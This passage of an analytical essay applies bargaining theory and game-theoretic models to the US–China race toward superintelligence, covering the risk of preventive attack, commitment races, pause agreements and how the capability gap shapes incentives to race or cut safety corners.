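This applies even if the trailing power doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage through oil. Chinese leaders could similarly worry less about an American invasion than about the terms Washington could dictate if it had superintelligence.

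A cost of 0.10 is very low for a war between nuclear powers. If the two sides' costs add up to more than the whole dispute is worth, no shift is large enough, because the leader's chance of winning can't rise by more than 1. The costs of a nuclear war would probably exceed that limit for most issues. This is less certain if the trailing power believes its survival is at stake, or if it expects a limited attack to stay limited.

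### Jumps and small steps

Powell also discusses disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. If each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the side that is gaining can make a series of demands, each just small enough for its rival to accept, and the two never fight. A sudden jump in the balance can lead to war. In Powell's version of the model, if war would destroy a fifth of what the states are fighting over, a jump of about 0.25 in the chance of winning makes war certain.

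A leader whose chance of winning rose by 0.35 all at once would cross that threshold, but a leader that gained 0.05 from each of seven concessions might not, which is a formal counterpart to salami slicing.

The political scientist Jack Levy also thinks that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important military threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. AI has no threshold that governments recognize as clearly. This may delay an attack, or it may concentrate the danger in a short period if governments suddenly agree that a threshold is near.

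### When nobody knows how large the shift will be

So far, both sides have known what was coming. Suppose instead that the trailing power thinks the large shift will happen with probability *q*, and that otherwise the leader's chance of winning will stay at 0.60. If the leader later concedes as much as it credibly can, waiting is worth 0.15 to the trailing power if the shift happens and 0.50 if it doesn't. Attacking now is worth 0.30, so the trailing power should attack only if *q* is above 57%.

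Waiting is even better for the rival if it can learn more before its opportunity disappears. Suppose it will know the truth in six months, when the leader's chance of winning will still be only 0.65. If the news is bad, the rival can attack then and get 0.25. Attacking now is better only if *q* is above 80%. So a leader is safer if its rival expects to see a decisive advance in time to respond, because a rival that expects to find out too late has to act on weaker evidence.

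RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a bilingual summary of a paper on the AI race, likewise suggests that uncertainty could either make the pressure for preventive action especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

The two sides may also disagree about the current balance of power. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised it. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.65. With costs of 0.10, each expects 0.55 from a war. No division can give both that much, so they may fight even if neither expects the balance to change.

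Fearon describes a similar disagreement before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904. Russian leaders thought their military could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But it couldn't prove that improvement to the Russians without risking the plans that gave it a chance of winning. An AI developer that keeps its best evidence confidential puts its government in a similar position.

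### How likely is a preventive attack over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the race might lead to preventive war in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms but gave no numerical estimate. They also judged that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same findings.

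Their analysis depends on four variables:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable, including conflict over excessive demands once the rival is stronger

The first and third correspond to the two sides of the condition above. The second matters because an attack that delays a project by a month does little to prevent the shift. The fourth includes the fear of a bad peace that Fearon described.

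According to passages from the study quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in this, because telling officials how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but could also persuade them that an attack is worth the risk.

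The finding about monopolies means that the leader may be the one to attack. A state that got AGI first would have an advantage that its rival was about to erode. If its chance of winning a war would fall from 0.95 to 0.60 once the rival caught up, it would face the same 0.35 shift from the other side, and the same condition would apply. It might also expect a war to do it less harm while it had the monopoly. A leader's opportunity can therefore expire too, so a trailing power that is catching up can't assume the danger has passed.

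Katzke and Futerman (2024) are much more alarmed in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. They argue that, on these assumptions, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.

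A nuclear-armed rival might judge that it could attack an American superintelligence project with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons without starting an all-out war, which could be as bad for it as an American superintelligence. It would know that the United States also wanted to avoid nuclear war and so might not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The rival would have to attack before the project succeeded, because a decisive American advantage would by definition leave it unable to deter the United States.

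Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rival may not realize how important superintelligence is, the leader may keep the project secret, or the rival may believe it can win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale, and that the rival would believe it could win only if the race were close, in which case the leader might lose.

They also point out that American advocates give rivals reasons to worry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority." Such statements may attract support at home, but they may also make a foreign government more confident that the shift is coming, which raises *q* in the earlier example.

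The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Katzke and Futerman adopt their assumptions to criticize the case for racing and don't argue that the assumptions are true. Burdette and Demelash also find that the risk is highest under nearly the same assumptions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to superintelligence and concludes that both, especially the inability to commit, contribute to a significant risk. The main disagreement is over how likely leaders are to believe that a large, rapid shift is coming.

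Rendall and colleagues describe several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence might develop slowly enough for other states to adapt, new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, and some analysts think espionage would make any lead temporary. The three authors still regard war as one of the main dangers of a race, partly because even unjustified fears could make governments quick to act in a crisis.

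Chinese leaders may not want to attack at all. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that they could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they need, and expect to put it to better use. Sabotage might then backfire by damaging research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

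Mueller assumes that AGI won't appear before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb it. The pace of progress in 2026 makes the first assumption less likely to hold. The second depends on how quickly factories, training and organizations can change, and AI has not yet sped these up as much as software development. If the second assumption holds, the military balance will shift well after the technical breakthrough, and a rival will have more time to respond without going to war.

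The leader can also make an attack less useful. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

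Mueller's chapter identifies two drawbacks of protection. The leader pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can then look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also does little to deter a nearly free cyberattack, because a state has little reason not to try one even if it will probably fail. Timing is another problem, because a leader that announces its data centers will be safe in two years gives its rival two years in which an attack would work better than it would afterward.

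### What states have done when time was against them

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and undermine Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger.

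Fearon still doubts that this logic produced the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Levy adds that they insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so they could blame Russia. A government planning a preventive attack over AI might also try to provoke its rival, which would make an actual provocation harder to interpret.

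The American nuclear monopoly is a more encouraging case. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew this would not last. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. The Truman administration never attacked, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, after he spoke publicly about striking Soviet nuclear sites.

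An attack would have been very dangerous because the United States had few bombs in the early years and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American officials also thought they had more time. Their intelligence services had named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets first tested one in August 1949. Truman's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it knew its advantage would end within months.

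American and Soviet officials later had similar deliberations about China. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to attack its nuclear program and explored Soviet cooperation, but President Lyndon Johnson did not order an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. After border clashes in 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike Chinese nuclear sites and sounded out the American reaction, but they did not strike either. By then China had a small nuclear arsenal and could have destroyed a Soviet city with weapons that survived a strike.

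States have been bolder against weaker opponents. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. The United States attacked Iran again in 2026, so the first strikes evidently did not settle the matter. A trailing power that attacked a data center might also have to attack again, and by then the leader would have had time to prepare.

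In a 2010 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked or seriously considered attacking other countries' nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. They found that this was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state developing the weapons was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. American and Chinese interests clearly diverge, but their forces have not fought a war against each other since Korea. The United States is also not highly autocratic, unlike the states whose programs were more likely to be targeted.

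Iraq and Syria, like Iran, had no nuclear weapons and faced a much stronger air force. These cases are therefore weak evidence that China would attack the United States, but somewhat better evidence about what a leader with an AI monopoly might do to a country without a nuclear deterrent.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 better fits the case of a desperate trailing power. The United States had cut off Japan's main source of oil and was building a navy that Japan could not match. Japanese leaders knew that the United States had far greater industrial power, and many doubted that they could win a long war, but they expected to grow weaker with each month they waited. American chip controls put a milder version of this pressure on China. The comparison is limited because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, while neither the United States nor Japan had them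 in 1941.

### When both sides commit before seeing the other's move

Schelling's two bargainers, bargaining by letter, could each sign a binding offer before learning that the other had done the same. Governments could make the same mistake if, for example, the United States passed a law requiring the fastest possible development of superintelligence in the same week that China's leaders gave their military standing orders to stop it. Each would have acted to make the other yield, but too late to influence the other's decision.

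Suppose each side can either commit to press or wait. If only one commits, it gets 4, and the other yields and gets 2. If both commit, they collide and get 0. If both wait, they compromise and get 3 each. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the ability to commit has only moved the contest to an earlier stage. If neither side has reason to expect the other to hold back, in equilibrium each commits with probability one third, and both commit one time in nine.

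The danger that both sides will commit increases when each is slow to learn of the other's commitment. Suppose each side will commit on a random day of a 100-day crisis unless it first notices that the other has committed. If noticing takes one day, the chance that both commit is about 2%. If it takes 20 days, the chance is 36%. The other side would notice a public speech within a day, but it may take 20 days to notice secret orders or changes to military software.

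The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a more extreme version in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*. If the first to commit wins, each side wants to commit earlier than the other. Both may then commit before thinking about what they are committing to, and some of those commitments will be disastrous.

Kokotajlo was mainly concerned with advanced AI systems that can predict each other. Such a system might gain an advantage by committing before it considers what its opponent will do. If it first worked out that the opponent would stand firm, it would see that yielding was best, and an opponent that foresaw this would have reason to stand firm. Refusing to think about the opponent can then serve the same purpose as being out of reach does in Schelling's account.

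Governments are less exposed to this problem because they usually take months to pass laws or move forces, and their rivals can watch. They can also reverse their decisions. But Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might give states new ways to make binding commitments, which could help with coercion as well as cooperation. A government that handed its policy to a system it could not overrule could commit much faster than a legislature can.

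Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Kokotajlo that such races happen only if agents reward whoever commits first. In his example, two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. The second can accept the demand with a probability slightly below five sixths. The first then gets slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than an even split.

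In the game above, a side could adopt a policy of yielding to a commitment only 70% of the time. Its rival would then get 2.8 on average by committing, which is less than the 3 it could get by waiting. If the rival commits anyway, the side using the policy gets 1.4 on average instead of 2, and both face a 30% chance of collision. The policy also has to be known in advance, so it is itself a commitment. And it works only if both sides roughly agree on what is fair, which is doubtful when one has most of the computing power.

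Another solution is for both sides to leave themselves a way out, so that they can end a collision. But the economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that bargainers who can revoke their commitments by accepting a penalty may still reach an impasse, because each may gamble that the other will back down. If the penalty were 1, a side could still get 1 by yielding instead of 0 by pressing on, but this option would also make its commitment less persuasive.

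Conditional commitments can avoid the collision without giving up as much. Suppose each side commits to compromise if the other has made the same commitment, and to press otherwise. If both do this, each gets 3. Neither has a reason to switch, because a side that committed unconditionally instead would meet a rival bound to press and get 0, and a side that waited would have to yield and get 2.

This works only if each side can verify the other's conditions. Two computer programs might be able to inspect each other's code, but governments can keep orders secret or interpret them differently. A safer condition would be to give way whenever the rival has already committed. That avoids a collision even if the rival's commitment is unconditional, but it also gives the rival a good reason to make one.

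The two sides could also agree on what to do if their commitments clash. Powell observes that war is in effect a destructive lottery, so both sides would be better off with a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as it would have in a war but destroyed nothing. This is true even if they can't divide what they are fighting over. But the loser could refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

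A waiting period is simpler. If each side needs 20 days to notice the other's commitments, and every commitment takes effect 30 days after it is made, both will learn about a clash while at least one can still withdraw. They need to have agreed which of them should. A waiting period doesn't protect either side from a rival that secretly makes a commitment with immediate effect, and the delay hurts the trailing power more if its threat is about to expire. To get its rival to accept the delay, the leader may therefore have to pause the advance that is making the threat expire.

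## How the size of the gap changes who gains from a commitment

If the leader pauses, its rival can either pause too or use the time to catch up. In the game of Chicken, a side that commits itself to pressing ahead makes the other yield. Most formal models of the AI race instead treat racing as a choice of speed over safety, where the main danger is an accident that would hurt both sides, whoever caused it. In these models, a vow to race can be useless or even harmful to the side that makes it.

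### Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt or Chicken

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two equal countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

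Racing alone therefore raises a country's average prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the gain is smaller than *c*, each country wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. This is a coordination game, or Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

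Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so that the gain is 2. The table shows one country's payoffs for different costs. The last row adds a cost of 3 to each country if both race, for example because this could lead to war.

| Game | Both hold back | This country races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (*c* = 1) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt (*c* = 3) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
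| Chicken (*c* = 1, plus 3 if both race) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding vow to race changes nothing, because the rival was going to race anyway. In the Stag Hunt, it hurts both sides, because a rival that might have held back now races, and each gets 3 instead of 6. The vow makes the rival yield only in Chicken. A binding vow to hold back works well in the Stag Hunt, because the rival then holds back too, but in the other two games the rival would exploit it by racing.

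Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model, it could arise only if the slower country were more likely to finish first and either coming second were better than coming first or the cost of acceleration were negative. This is because they assume that one racing country creates the full danger. If the rival is already racing, a country adds no danger by joining in, so it has no reason to yield. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one, as in the last row of the table.

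Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Suppose mutual restraint is worth zero, and a country that builds superintelligence alone has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe and losing *D*, and otherwise gains *W*. Building it is better than mutual restraint only if *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

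The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a country can lose only if its rival builds. But it does affect how much each side has to trust the other. Suppose *W* is 10, *D* is 90 and *q* is 20%, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. If losing to a safe superintelligence does a country 10 units of harm, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 56% likely to build. If the harm is 50, that figure falls to 29%. A country that greatly fears losing may therefore race even though it would prefer that both sides hold back.

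Officials also disagree about the game, though not in these terms. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. In the same article, Chinese experts interpret American technology leaders' calls for a slowdown as another way to contain China. If Chinese leaders agree, they will see mutual restraint as a way to keep China in second place. The RAND model cannot represent this concern because its two countries are equal.

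### A model with a leader and a trailing power

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the capability gap explicitly. Each of two states chooses to race toward superintelligence or to pause. Their model has five variables:

- Δ, the leader's advantage in capability, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size
- *W*, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
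- *C*, the cost to each side of an uncontrolled superintelligence, which can be larger than the value of winning
- σ, the uncertainty of the technology. When it is high, even a large gap does not settle who wins.
- *s*, the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A "pause" in this model does not stop the contest. Either state can still win after pausing, and it will then win safely. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

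*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing alone is equivalent to moving the gap by 0.15 in the racing state's favor. If only the leader races, Δ + 0.15 replaces Δ in the formula, and if only the trailing power races, Δ − 0.15 replaces it. The expected payoff to state *i*, whose rival is *j*, is then

(chance that *i* wins) × [*s_i* − (1 − *s_i*)*C*] + (chance that *j* wins) × [*s_j*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s_j*)*C*]

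Each state has two thresholds for *C*, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. Let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *p* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause if

- its rival pauses and *C* is at least *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*p* / (1 − *s*) − 1
- its rival races and *C* is at least *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*p* / (1 − *s*) − 1

The trailing power faces the stronger rival, so its *p* is larger and both of its thresholds are higher. It has to fear a catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause.

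The four thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds:

| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing power races |

Trust is a Stag Hunt, and Preemption includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicken, in which each state wants to race if its rival pauses and to pause if its rival races, is missing again because the formulas imply that neither state has both preferences as long as *C* is not negative.

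### One case in numbers

Roussel and colleagues map the worlds but don't list the payoffs for a particular case. The table below is a separate calculation that applies their formulas to a gap of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2, with the winner's advantage and the loss from catastrophe both set to 1. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, followed by the trailing power's.

| | Trailing power pauses | Trailing power races |
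|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.497, 0.306 |
| Leader races | 0.596, 0.020 | 0.471, 0.079 |

The leader does better by pausing than by racing, whether the trailing power pauses (0.731 against 0.596) or races (0.497 against 0.471). The trailing power does better by racing than by pausing, whether the leader pauses (0.306 against 0.269) or races (0.079 against 0.020). So the leader pauses and the trailing power races, an outcome called Subversion.

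A plain commitment to race helps neither side. If the leader commits to racing, the trailing power still races, and the leader gets 0.471 instead of 0.497. If the trailing power commits to racing, nothing changes, because it would have raced anyway and the leader still pauses. A commitment to pause also helps neither side. The leader would pause without one, and the trailing power would lose 0.037 by making one.

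The leader does benefit from committing to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. The trailing power would then have to choose between a mutual pause, worth 0.269 to it, and a mutual race, worth 0.079. It would pause, and the leader's payoff would rise from 0.497 to 0.731. The trailing power would be slightly worse off than without the commitment, so it would have a reason to prevent the leader from making one.

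### Why the leader's vow is hard to believe

The leader's vow to pause if the trailing power pauses is easy to believe, because the leader would want to pause in that case. But its vow to race if the trailing power races is what Schelling calls a threat rather than a warning, since the leader would do better by staying paused. Joining the race would raise the leader's chance of winning from 56% to 73%, but it would also raise the chance of a catastrophe from 7% to 15%.

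In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each side would readily answer racing with racing, but its rival doubts that it would keep a promise to hold back.

In the numerical example, the trailing power should pause if it thinks there is more than a 16% chance that the leader would answer racing with racing. Carrying out the threat would lower the leader's payoff by only 0.025, so a fairly small loss of reputation or political support from backing down could make the threat believable.

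Some evidence also suggests that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a repeated race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more right away but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had made one in the previous round. Participants risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for both players, and a government deciding whether to risk a catastrophe may be more careful.

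A leader that fears AI less can more convincingly threaten to answer racing with racing. With the other numbers unchanged, it would want to carry out that threat if it rated the harm from a catastrophe below 0.70 instead of at 1. American signals about this are mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. A Chinese official who took their statements seriously would expect the United States to stay paused even if China raced. But Johnson's opposition to a moratorium suggests that Congress might not let American companies fall behind.

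The leader could instead try to convince its rival that the danger is greater. If the trailing power put the harm from a catastrophe above 1.57, it would pause as long as the leader did, and the leader would not need a threat. But the leader would gain from persuading its rival even if the warning were inaccurate, so the rival has reason to be skeptical. The suspicion of containment that Qi describes is a natural response from a country in this position.

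A different punishment might be more believable than joining a dangerous race. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must "be prepared to use the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the example, a penalty that lowered the trailing power's payoff by slightly more than 0.037 would make it pause. The leader could also compensate its rival for pausing, since the leader would gain 0.235, about six times what the trailing power would lose.

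### Whether a paused leader really falls behind

The leader's reluctance to restart depends on what it would lose by staying paused. In the example, a paused leader still has a 56% chance of beating a rival that races. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement with a harsher assumption, that a country that stays paused while the other secretly advances loses all of its strategic control over the technology. Once the paused country discovers the cheating, it will restart if the control it expects to recover is worth more than the extra development cost and the added risk to everything else it values.

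In Gan's example, strategic control is worth 1.2 and the costs are 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible. But if the country valued survival without strategic control four times as highly, the costs would rise to 1.4 and it would stay paused. Here too, a country with more to lose from a catastrophe makes a less credible threat.

Gan's own simulation gives reason to doubt the harsher assumption. A trailing power that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but once ahead it can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research is much slower. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the last milestone first, in month 39.6. So restarting early is worth the risk mainly if the rival could do lasting damage with a temporary lead, for example by using its AI in a military crisis.

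The leader also needs enough time to respond. In the same simulation, a trailing power that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it runs out of these as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. So if China matched American computing power, the United States would have less time to respond to Chinese cheating, even if Chinese models were still six months behind.

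In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a pause in which the leader gives up its lead. They model two competing firms but suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady rate. In the cooperative outcome, the leader slows down while the trailing firm races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research.

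In one numerical example, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing immediately. If it slows down and the trailing firm keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets only 0.3396, so it slows down only if it trusts the trailing firm to stop at parity. In this example, the trailing firm has to make the believable promise, and in return it gets equality rather than second place. This cooperation is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for some time before releasing them, because a firm that breaks the deal can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

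### From a narrow gap to a wide one

The next table repeats the earlier calculation for four gaps, with all other values unchanged. The second column gives the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The third gives the outcome, and the fourth shows how much each power, leader first, would gain or lose if both paused instead. The last column shows how much the leader would gain or lose by racing rather than staying paused once its rival races.

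| Gap | Leader's chance of winning | Outcome without commitments | Change if both pause instead | Leader's gain from carrying out its threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 54% | Both race or both pause | +0.231, +0.219 (compared with a race) | +0.049 |
| 0.10 | 62% | Both race | +0.243, +0.207 | +0.026 |
| 0.20 | 73% | Leader pauses, trailing power races | +0.235, −0.038 | −0.025 |
| 0.40 | 88% | Leader pauses, trailing power races | +0.137, −0.037 | −0.145 |

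When the gap is smallest, the two sides are in a Stag Hunt. If either can convince the other that it will pause, the other will pause too. Both benefit from this commitment, and neither would want to break it.

With a gap of 0.10, both sides race if they make no commitments, but both would prefer a mutual pause. The leader can bring one about by promising to match its rival's choice, and the promise is credible because the leader would want to keep it. The same promise from the trailing power would also work if it were binding, but the trailing power would be tempted to break it, since it gets 0.394 from racing against a paused leader and only 0.378 from a mutual pause.

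The leader's threat stops being credible by itself once the gap exceeds about 0.154, where the leader has a 68% chance of winning. Beyond that point, a mutual pause also makes the trailing power worse off, so the leader has to impose the pause or compensate the trailing power for it. The leader gains less from a mutual pause as the gap widens, because a leader that is very far ahead will probably win even if its rival races.

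Catching up partway can hurt the trailing power. At a gap of 0.20, its payoff is 0.306, because it races while the leader pauses. If it narrows the gap to 0.10 and neither side makes a commitment, the leader starts racing and the trailing power's payoff falls to 0.171. The change is so abrupt partly because the model allows only racing or pausing, while a real government could speed up gradually.

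The gaps in the table do not convert directly into months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the American advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI computing power, and much less from a research lead of a few months. The lower rows of the table probably describe the United States and China better if computing power decides who wins, but the upper rows may be closer if research ideas matter most and spread quickly. The two governments could also disagree about which matters more, and the United States might then make a threat that it considers credible but China does not.

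The results also depend on how uncertain the technology is. With the values used here, Preemption appears only at intermediate gaps, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as the usual outcome near parity. If uncertainty falls from 0.2 to 0.1, speed matters more, and two equal rivals both race.

### When a trailing power cuts corners

In the example, the trailing power races even when it is far behind. One reason is that only the winner's safety level matters in Roussel and colleagues' model, so a state that races and loses causes no harm. A trailing power that is almost certain to lose therefore takes hardly any risk by racing.

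*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), drops that assumption. It models two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that deploys a version at the limit of its knowledge may cause a disaster that harms both states, even if it had little chance of winning.

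In this model, winning is worth 0, a shared disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two states, from 0 to 1. A simplified version, in which the trailing power will certainly lose if it waits, shows the effect of enmity most clearly. Suppose deploying early has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. It also gives a capable trailing power a 29% chance of winning, but a weak one only a 4% chance. Otherwise, the trailing power loses.

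| Trailing power | Enmity | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.47 |
| Capable | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Weak | 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.62 |

The trailing power cuts corners only if it is capable and enmity with its rival is high. If enmity is low, losing is not bad enough to justify risking disaster, and if the trailing power is weak, taking the risk gives it too little chance of winning. In the full model, waiting also gives the trailing power a chance to catch up, so it needs a stronger reason to take the risk.

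The trailing power may become more careful after catching up, because it then understands the technology better and can reach the same performance more safely. In one illustration in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the risk of a disaster falls from 11% to 1%. According to the paper, a close race can therefore be safer than one in which a capable power trails just behind a bitter rival. If enmity is moderate or the trailing power is weak, the close race is more dangerous, because the trailing power starts deploying the technology only once it has caught up.

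These conclusions describe the safest outcome that the two states could settle on. They also assume that each state would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Chinese leaders who thought an American superintelligence would be as bad as the disaster would be more reckless than the model predicts.

A capable trailing power with a bitter rival already wants to cut corners, so it does not have to bind itself to do so. But its threat to cut corners may not slow the leader down. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders sometimes respond by taking more risk, to win before the trailing power causes a disaster. The threat can then speed up the race and make an accident more likely.

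Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a less favorable conclusion about close races. In their model, two states make a single choice between safety and performance. If they learn they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn they are close, they cut safety sharply to get ahead. The states can't wait and learn to use the technology safely, an option that makes a tie less dangerous in the working paper by Stafford and colleagues.

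The effect of revealing the gap depends on how decisive a small lead is. If a small lead is very decisive, the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private. Otherwise, public information makes the race safer on average. A leader that is far ahead can therefore reduce the danger by proving its lead, while one that is only slightly ahead may provoke its rival into cutting corners on safety by doing the same.

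The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence that falling behind encourages risk. Participants who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe option less often, and those who were behind more often. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between bitter and friendly rivals.

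### Adding sabotage to the calculation

Some of these models count war among the disasters that haste can cause, but none lets either side attack the other's project, so the trailing power cannot choose sabotage. This omission matters because sabotage, and any war it led to, would make a race between two states more harmful than a race by one. In the RAND example, that condition turned the game back into Chicken.

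Suppose, in the numerical case with a gap of 0.2, sabotage and the risk of war lower each side's payoff from a mutual race by another 0.10. The trailing power's payoff from a mutual race falls from 0.079 to −0.021, so it would now rather yield to a racing leader and get 0.020. A plain vow by the leader to race, which was useless before, would raise the leader's payoff from 0.497 to 0.596 and reduce the trailing power's from 0.306 to 0.020. Any extra loss above 0.058 has this effect.

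But the leader would have to bind itself before its rival acted. If the trailing power is already racing, the leader now loses 0.125 by joining in, instead of 0.025, so its threat to do so is less believable. The trailing power could weaken the threat further by preparing to sabotage any American project that joined the race. It could then keep racing while the leader waited, perhaps without ever carrying out an attack. Sabotage therefore makes it much more important which side commits first.

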